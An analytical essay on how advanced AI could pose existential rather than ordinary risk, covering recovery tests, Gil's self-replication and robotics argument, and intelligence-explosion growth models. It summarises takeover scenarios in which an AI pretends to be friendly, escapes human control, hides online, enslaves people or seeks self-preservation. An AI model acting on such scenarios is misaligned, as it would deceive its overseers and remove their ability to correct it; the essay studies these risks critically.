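# How advanced AI could become an existential risk rather than an ordinary technology risk

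## What makes a risk existential rather than ordinary?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) lists loss of control over AI among the proposed causes of extinction, but notes that many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

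This disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about what kind of risk it poses. Most technologies cause harm that people survive, study and correct, and some researchers expect the same of AI. Others argue that AI could cause harm that people could not survive or correct. In one well-known version of their argument, software starts to improve and copy itself, then gains physical power through robots.

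### Existential risk and its endpoints

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. A disaster is "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it destroys its victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them, though both would be horrible.

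Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divided existential catastrophes according to what becomes locked in. The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar division to AI and define three endpoints:

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
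- **Irreversible collapse**: people may live on, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to recreate today's institutions or technology.
- **Permanent disempowerment**: people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilisation, along with every realistic means of winning it back.

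Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment should be kept apart because evidence for one is not evidence for another. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm would reach everybody, including people in remote places who depend little on modern infrastructure. Someone who predicts irreversible collapse can accept that many people would survive, but has to explain why they could never rebuild, not just why they would fail to do so within a century. Disempowerment may not involve a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more reliable. Each transfer could be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. This delegation is harmless as long as people can reverse it.

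Some of these definitions depend on values as well as facts. Even extinction needs a qualification, because humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. Greaves concludes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. Disempowerment is harder to classify. A comfortable population with no say over its future does not obviously fit Ord's definition of dystopia, a world with little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling disempowerment existential requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

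Bostrom's original scheme also counted as existential any future in which human life continues but never develops into a "posthuman" society of technologically enhanced beings. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, describes its first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Readers who have no interest in that ideal can still regard extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as disasters.

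### How people manage ordinary technology risk

An ordinary technology risk is the risk of an accident or misuse that, however harmful, leaves people able to stop the cause, recover and learn. The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, posed this kind of risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives a detailed account in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

The de Havilland Comet entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard, and the inquiry blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while the company modified every part its engineers suspected, but they did not suspect metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

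This time the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators submerged a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and after 1,830 simulated ones it tore open at the corner of a squarish window. Wreckage recovered from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of fatigue.

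De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its prototype cabin had lasted 16,000 cycles against a planned life of 10,000. But the company had earlier pumped that cabin up to twice its working pressure. The overload altered the metal at the window corners, making the prototype more resistant to fatigue than any Comet carrying passengers. In July 1956 a revised British rule required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a cabin that had not been through strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service in a new version four years after the grounding.

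Several things made this recovery possible. The crashes killed the people on board but left everyone else able to respond. The authorities could ground every Comet and keep it grounded. Investigators had wreckage to examine and intact aircraft to test. They could also try again after a wrong first diagnosis, although the mistaken repair of early 1954 led to 21 deaths.

The same process continues today, and aviation can become safer even when some lessons from accidents are lost. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. For investigations conducted between 2019 and 2023, it found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports in line with their treaty obligations.

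Bostrom's central claim is that this method fails for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Human habits and institutions developed in response to repeated disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents, which always left survivors to learn from them. Precautions against an existential risk have to come before the event. One exception is that people can sometimes learn from a milder version of the same hazard, as when small meteor impacts help them estimate the danger from large ones. How much this helps depends on how closely the small case resembles the large one, as the Comet's prototype cabin showed.

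### The recovery test

A risk is ordinary if, after the worst plausible event, people could stop the cause, survive and regain control, however dreadful the event. It is existential if that event would lead to extinction, or to irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain control of their future. Stopping the cause matters because a harm that nobody can stop, and that does not end by itself, may go on until nobody survives or the survivors can never regain control.

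The size of a catastrophe does not by itself make it existential, because even one that killed nearly everyone could fall short of extinction. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist whose team studied whether AI could wipe out humanity, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

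A pandemic that left survivors might still be existential if they could not recover. They could be too scattered to find one another, or unable to grow food, and the pathogen might still be circulating. We could not tell from the death toll which of these was true. Permanent disempowerment could also prevent recovery, even without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how existential an outcome is.

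The number of survivors also means less when the cause of the deaths persists. In a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to hurry, because it could deal with any survivors later. This assumes the loss of control, which sceptics dispute. The narrower point is still sound, because 800,000 survivors of a disease that has stopped spreading are much safer than 800,000 who still face an active opponent.

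Sienicki and Sienicki express the role of recovery in a simple formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints once C has happened. Then:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

As a hypothetical example, if the catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and humanity had a 99% chance of recovering, the first term would be 0.1%. If the chance of recovery were only 50%, the first term would be 5%, even though the catastrophe was no more likely. The second term covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, which an analyst who looked only for disasters would miss. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own for any of these quantities.

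The word "plausible" in this test is open to dispute. Bostrom treats risk as relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people were concerned that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the detonation as the first man-made existential risk because the people involved had some reason for doubt. This low standard is suitable for deciding which dangers to investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki set a higher standard for believing that a danger is real. They require a separate argument for each link between an initial failure and a permanent endpoint, and evidence for one link does not count as evidence for the next.

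### Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already come near the blurred boundary between ordinary and existential risk, so AI would not be the first technology to do so. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and crops would fail. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted less soot and milder effects. Nobody could halt such a war after the first failure and run tests, as investigators did with the Comet, but ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that it would probably not cause extinction directly. Experts are more divided on engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and Millett consider extinction from them extremely unlikely, while Ord puts the risk for the coming century as high as 1 in 30. In 2024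 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Trial and error is an unacceptable way to learn about either danger, although people would probably survive the worst case.

### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. "General" distinguishes it from a program that excels at a single task, such as chess. Cost matters because a system that matched an engineer at a hundred times the salary would change very little. AGI need not be conscious or independent. A company could in principle run one under close supervision, with no access to the outside world. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that cognitive ability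 does not by itself confer physical, economic or political power. A system also needs a way to influence the world, such as software tools, permissions or people who act on its advice.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and persuasion. This matters for the recovery test because people can usually stop a dangerous process when their understanding of it exceeds its ability to respond to them. They might lose that advantage against a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that less capable systems can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

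*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the whole solar system into a computer to find the answer, killing the person who asked. The harm comes from a goal that left out nearly everything people care about, not from hatred. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a system does exactly what a malicious user wants.

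Misalignment on its own is an engineering fault, and often a minor one. If people can notice that a system is pursuing the wrong aim, switch it off and retrain it, they can treat the problem much as investigators treated the Comet airliner's windows. Misalignment becomes an existential concern when the system is capable enough to prevent people from noticing or correcting it.

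## How could AI change from a tool into a threat to the species?

People can correct today's AI systems largely because those systems run on computers that people own, power and can switch off. The two-step argument about self-improving software and robots describes how people could lose that advantage. *AI Safety*, a blog post by the investor Elad Gil dated 31 March 2023, gives a clear version of this argument. Gil writes as an insider, and the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Elad Gil, Consigliere to Empire Builders*, lists OpenAI and the defence company Anduril among the firms Gil has invested in or advised.

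### Tool-level and species-level risk

Gil divides the dangers of AI into two levels. At the "technology level", AI is a tool that people misuse or that malfunctions. It might sway an election with false information, shut down a hospital or a power grid, or help design a virus that escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic. Gil even includes an AI that starts acting for itself, gathers money and power through the internet and manipulates society on a large scale. Many people could die in such disasters, but he considers the species safe because, in the worst case, people could shut down every data centre and computer in the world and start again.

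At the "species level", AI competes with humanity as another species might. Gil thinks this would take up to two breakthroughs. One is for AI to write better versions of itself and copy them, which would turn it from a tool into "digital life". Natural selection would then favour the versions best at obtaining computing power and electricity and at making more copies. Software reproduces much faster than animals, so AI could evolve quickly, and people might be unable to control the direction.

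Even then, AI would rely on people to do things in the physical world, and it would fail if they all died. A breakthrough in robotics would remove that dependence. Businesses have strong reasons to use robots to build houses, solar farms and data centres, and armed forces already use drones. Eventually robots could build their own factories and produce more machines. AI and people might trade peacefully at first, but Gil expects conflict in the end over resources such as land and lithium. He calls giving AI a physical form a one-way door. He also suggests that robotics alone may be enough to create the danger.

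### The argument as premises

Gil's argument has eight premises, and each needs its own support:

1. While AI is only software, people can survive any disaster it causes, because they can shut the computers down. Gil would have to show that they could do this in time, that they could live through the shutdown, and that the harm would stop when the computers did.
2. AI will write better versions of itself and run copies of them without human help. The evidence has to cover the whole job, including finding hardware and electricity, and not just writing code.
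3. Natural selection among these copies will favour those that seize resources. This requires copies that differ, pass on their differences, and multiply without people choosing which ones survive.
4. People will be unable to steer this evolution. Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes, so Gil would have to explain why people could not do something similar with software.
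5. Until machines can do physical work, AI needs people. This premise limits the danger, but only if the AI "knows" that it needs them and acts accordingly.
6. Robots will become able to build more robots, AI will control them, and people will then be unable to switch it off. Progress in robotics could establish the first of these claims without establishing the other two.
7. AI and people will come into conflict over resources. Gil would have to explain why AI would want these resources and why trade would break down.
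8. People will lose that conflict and never recover. Gil leaves this unstated, although a conflict could also end in a bargain, a stalemate or a human victory.

Gil's argument gets from a powerful technology to extinction by claiming that AI would fight people for resources and that people would lose. Gil offers the least support for these two claims. Engineers could one day demonstrate software that copies itself and robots that build factories, but neither demonstration would show that either claim is true.

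His 2023 evidence on self-improving software was also thin. He noted that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was writing nearly 40% of the code in files where programmers had enabled it, but writing code is only part of designing better AI. The evidence has since become stronger. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that an AI model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept using less advanced models.

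### Two safeguards before robots arrive

Gil argues that two safeguards protect people until robots become capable enough: people can switch AI off, and AI depends on people for its own survival. Both are weaker than he suggests.

His own example of a pandemic shows a problem with the off switch. Once a virus is spreading, shutting down the computer that helped design it will not cure anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that stopping the source of a harm may prevent further damage but leave the earlier effects in place. A worldwide shutdown would also be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers. The more these industries depend on computers, the more a shutdown would threaten people's supply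 of food, heating and medicine.

Neither problem shows that a tool-level disaster would cause extinction, since some people might survive both the pandemic and the shutdown. But Gil cannot conclude that a disaster is survivable just because the computers have an off switch. He also considers only whether the species would survive. An AI with enough money and influence could leave everyone alive while making sure nobody in authority ever ordered a shutdown. If this became permanent, it would be existential under the recovery test, even though Gil classes this kind of AI as a tool-level risk.

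The AI's need for people also offers only limited protection. It might deter a system that plans ahead and aims to keep running, but it would not prevent a catastrophic mistake. An AI might also need only some people, and it would not need them to be in charge. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that enslaves a small workforce to build the infrastructure it needs. Experts disagree about how long AI will depend on people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give estimates that are decades apart.

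### Self-improvement, self-replication and evolution

Gil's phrase "digital life" combines three processes that can happen separately.

Self-improvement means AI helps to build better AI. People could keep control of every copy while this happens. For example, a company might use one model to design the next and still decide when to run either. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, presents automated research as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Drexler sees no natural role in that process for an AI agent that transforms itself.

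An AI system self-replicates when it makes and runs working copies of itself without human help. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without becoming more intelligent. An AI model is harder to replicate because each copy needs suitable hardware, software and electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against using the number of copies to measure what a group of AI systems can do.

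Evolution requires copies that differ in ways they pass on, with some versions multiplying more than others. A model whose copies were all identical could spread to every computer on Earth without evolving. Software could also evolve without being able to rewrite itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe hypothetical ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It uses its earnings to pay people to install it on other computers and add new features. The most profitable versions could spread and improve while humans did all the programming.

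Self-improvement might produce an AI system that people cannot outwit. Self-replication could put copies of a system beyond its owners' reach, so switching off one machine would not be enough to stop it. Evolution could lead AI systems to compete for resources even if nobody designed them to.

Self-improvement and evolution may even work against each other. Gil says that evolution is messier than engineering, but an AI that deliberately writes a better version of itself is doing engineering. If it could test its successors well, it could remove the accidental variation that natural selection needs. The direction of evolution would also depend on who chose which copies to run. Customers and companies, if the choice were theirs, would tend to keep the systems that served them well. Gil allows for this when he says that selection might favour performing a task, but his warning depends on selection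 for gathering resources.

### Sentience and motive

Gil describes the new form of life as sentient, meaning that it has feelings or experiences, but none of his premises depends on this. There is no evidence that bacteria or computer worms feel anything, yet bacteria compete for food and computer worms spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. AI would not need feelings to take land or lithium, though if it were sentient, people might owe it a fair share of them.

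The argument needs some explanation of why AI would act against people. Gil mostly relies on natural selection, arguing that systems that grab resources will leave more copies than systems that do not. In a footnote, he equates this with "instrumental convergence". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) defines instrumental convergence differently, as the thesis that AIs are likely to pursue resources, self-preservation and self-improvement because these help them achieve other goals.

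Natural selection needs a population of varied copies, none of which has to plan. Instrumental convergence could apply to a single AI with no copies or competitors, as long as it could plan. Gil's argument could therefore still hold if one of these two explanations failed, but not if both did.

Another possibility is that an AI's motive to preserve itself depends on its design. A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, argues that evolved minds developed an instinct for self-preservation because it helped them survive, but that whether AGI would develop one depends on its designers' choices. If so, engineers could prevent the motive from arising as long as they controlled how AI systems were made. They could do much less to prevent it once systems were copying themselves, with variations, outside anyone's control.

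### Bostrom's four phases

Gil was not the first to describe the danger in stages. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sketched a possible takeover by a single AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives four phases:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly useful in improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows.
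3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. Overt implementation: the AI carries out its plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove any opposition.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with one superpower might use it to acquire others. It could then invent the machines it needed or persuade people to act for it, so Bostrom's account has no separate robotics phase. In Gil's version, people build the robots because robots are profitable.

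The two accounts therefore differ in how much warning people would get. Everyone could watch the robot industry grow, although its profits would make it hard to stop. Bostrom's AI hides its intentions until it is ready to act, so the period before a takeover might look like a success for its developers. His scenario also does not rely on natural selection, because the AI has a goal from the start and seeks power to achieve it.

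The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

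One reader in the group pointed out that much of humanity's power came from knowledge accumulated over the past 20,000 years, which supports Davis's view that intelligence alone is not enough. But an AI could learn that knowledge without having to rediscover it. Davis's objection is less of a problem for Gil, who treats gaining physical power as a separate step from becoming more intelligent.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's stages

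Turchin and Denkenberger start from a timeline much like Bostrom's, but they argue that AI could cause a global catastrophe at any point along it. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and divide the development of AI into three stages:

- Narrow AI may be superhuman in one area, but lacks general intelligence and depends on people. The dangers include a virus that hijacks machines around the world, or a mistaken command to a robot army.
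- Young AI is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent. It has begun to improve itself, and may turn against its creators, escape and hide on the internet.
- Mature AI has taken control of the Earth and may later expand into space. The dangers include a badly chosen goal, a war with another AI, and a breakdown of the AI itself.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect the risk to peak during the young stage. A young AI would have little time to act, because its owners might shut it down or a rival might overtake it. To illustrate how close the race could be, they assume that about 100 teams will create AGI at evenly spaced times over two years, which would leave about seven days between one team and the next. Both inputs are rough guesses, so the seven-day gap is only illustrative.

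An AI that needed to act quickly might use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a simple biological weapon. However, a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories that an AI at an early stage still needed. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that such an AI could use enslaved people until nanotechnology could replace them, which adds another speculative technology to the scenario. A more advanced AI could perhaps take control without killing anyone, whereas in Gil's account AI becomes more dangerous at each step.

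Turchin and Denkenberger also describe routes that do not involve self-improvement. A nuclear superpower might use narrow AI to strengthen its secret service and gain a decisive advantage over other countries. A government would then take control, using AI as its tool. They consider this advantage weaker than the one a superintelligence could gain, and say that using it might require a war.

At the mature stage, if an AI that ran the world's essential services broke down or was shut down, those services would stop too. Gil's hope of switching AI off would then be little comfort to people who could not live without it. Turchin and Denkenberger do not estimate the relative probability of their several dozen scenarios, so the length of their list is little evidence of the overall level of risk.

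### Necessary, sufficient or accelerating?

These accounts disagree about which developments matter. Three questions help to compare them:

- Is the step necessary? It is if AI could not cause an existential outcome without it. A single credible route that avoids the step is enough to show that it is unnecessary.
- Is it sufficient? It is if the step would lead to an existential outcome without any further development. A credible way for people to take the step and remain safe shows that it is not sufficient.
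- Does it only accelerate or enlarge the danger? It does if an existential outcome could happen without the step and need not follow from it, but the step makes that outcome more likely or brings it closer.

Let E be an existential outcome caused by AI and S the step in question. If S is necessary, P(E | not S) = 0. If S is sufficient, P(E | S) = 1. If S is neither but makes the outcome more likely, P(E | S) is greater than P(E | not S). A fair comparison has to keep other conditions the same. For example, a world with advanced robots would probably also have more capable AI, which might be the real source of the extra danger.

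When Gil says that robotics may be sufficient, he seems to mean that no other technological breakthrough would be needed. AI would still have to come into conflict with people and defeat them, and hardly any technology would be sufficient in the strict sense of guaranteeing that outcome.

Whether an AI would need robots can also depend on the outcome. It may need robots, or some other replacement for human labour, to kill everyone and then keep running, because something has to maintain the power stations. An AI that causes extinction and then stops working itself would not need them. Permanent disempowerment would not require them either, because people could continue to do the physical work.

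In Gil's account, self-improving software is neither necessary nor sufficient for extinction, because robotics could create the danger without it and self-improving AI might still need people. Self-improvement could still make dangerous AI arrive sooner or be harder to control. Bostrom gives self-improvement a much larger role, because in his scenario the AI's other powers can follow from it.

### Banning advanced robots

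One remedy Gil considers is a ban on advanced robotics, which he presents as an option for people who think the critical moment comes when AI can use robots to manipulate the physical world. He doubts that alignment research can defend against species-level risk, because natural selection might eventually override the aims developers gave their systems.

A ban would prevent the danger only if AI needed robots to cause it. Even if robots were sufficient, AI might have other ways to cause the same harm. Gil himself says that AI without robots could affect the physical world through people.

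The ban would also have to work in every country able to build advanced robots. Governments would need to agree on which machines were too advanced, and then give up the benefits of those machines. Gil expects strong economic resistance, citing robotic surgery and house building as examples of what people would lose. Military uses would make agreement harder, since a country that obeyed the ban could fear an attack by one that did not.

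Even a successful ban on robots would leave existing AI software in place. If that software could copy itself and evolve, people would still have to rely on being able to switch it off, and shutting down computers worldwide would become more costly as more industries came to depend on them. A ban could still be useful if robots only accelerated the danger, because keeping AI dependent on human labour for longer would give people more time to find and correct problems.

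## How would AI that improves itself change the risk?

Gil's first breakthrough combines self-improvement with copying and evolution, but self-improvement could change the risk even if people kept control of every copy. It could make AI advance much faster, leaving people less time to notice a fault, find its cause and fix it. Recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI helps build the next, could lead to an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress.

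### Good's argument

The classic argument about self-improving AI comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in a 1965 passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind".

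This conclusion does not follow from Good's premises alone. Suppose one machine adds a unit of ability, its successor adds half a unit, and the next adds a quarter. Every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches two units. Good also did not say how long each redesign would take. If each one took a decade, the process might look like ordinary technological progress.

Good's requirement that AI surpass people at everything is also stricter than necessary. AI can speed up AI research before it reaches that point, and Ord counts as recursive self-improvement even cases in which people still do almost all the work. The important question is whether each improvement speeds up or delays the next.

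### A model of the loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

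Most attempts to model this loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe obstacles:

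- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows down the next.

If the number of researchers stayed the same, ideas would get harder to find and the percentage growth in A would fall. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had kept rising.

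Automation could replace population growth. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, only A can change the rate. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the percentage growth rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate.

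Researchers usually express this as r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, so that progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both definitions put r above 1 when λ exceeds β, but they can give different values. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give 1.5 on the usual definition and 1.2 on Ord's.

With those values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into a limited time:

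6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 2^−0.2) ≈ 46 months

The first five doublings take about 23 months and make the software 32 times as efficient. The next five take less than 12 months and bring the total gain to about 1,000 times. If we swap the two values, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the sixth takes a year.

The accelerating curve rises toward infinity as it approaches 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Proponents claim only that growth could follow the curve for a time, before physical or practical limits take over. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the model describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, not cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

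### The time each turn takes

Ord's main correction is to the vertical asymptote in Jones's equation. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but the real loop moves in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains become.

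Ord proves that a vertical asymptote exists if and only if the lengths of successive turns add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Large improvements therefore cannot compensate for turns that shorten too slowly. If the turns shorten only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that does meet the condition. In Ord's version, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The endless series of doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total.

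Now suppose that no turn can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory still has to make the new chips. The two versions are identical for the first four doublings and then separate:

| Doublings completed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 6 | 47.3 months | 51 months |
| 8 | 47.8 months | 57 months |
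| 12 | 47.99 months | 69 months |

If the doubling time can't fall below three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, instead of infinitely fast. They then keep doubling in speed every three months, compared with every two years at the start. That is still far quicker than any progress people have had to manage.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, partly answers this in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs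 more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. Ord accepts that they could become much shorter but expects them to reach a limit eventually.

In one path that Ord considers plausible, growth starts at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, settles at a faster exponential rate once generation times stop falling, and finally levels off. The danger does not depend on the exact shape of this curve, because even a constant tenfold speedup in research would produce a decade's progress every year.

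### Estimates of r

Whether progress would accelerate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compares its growth with improvements in software efficiency.

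Their central estimates for three branches of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use these figures to project progress after full automation. Averaging the three branches gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

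This calculation is less reliable than the values of r alone make it seem. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, but r is their ratio. Halving both would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months instead of 17. An average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Jones's model assumes that extra researchers get in one another's way.

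The time needed to train each new model is another difficulty for this calculation. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency doubles in about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more. A single run of that length would have to produce six doublings, unless companies could improve models without retraining them or make the runs much shorter. Both are possible, but nobody knows to what extent.

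The underlying data are weak too. Ideas spread between fields, so a count of papers on language models misses useful work in computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that software improved while computing power was also growing rapidly. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower if computing power were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them could make r higher.

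Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. They estimate that software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, while staff grew at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

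AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. If the supply of computers is fixed, a growing workforce might spend more of its time waiting for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider one simple model in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, and having more AI researchers raises only the remaining third. That divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1.

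How severe the bottleneck is depends on whether researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for progress to continue. If it is below 1, progress needs both, and a shortage of computing power eventually holds it back.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards using more computing power per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing between 2014 and 2024. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

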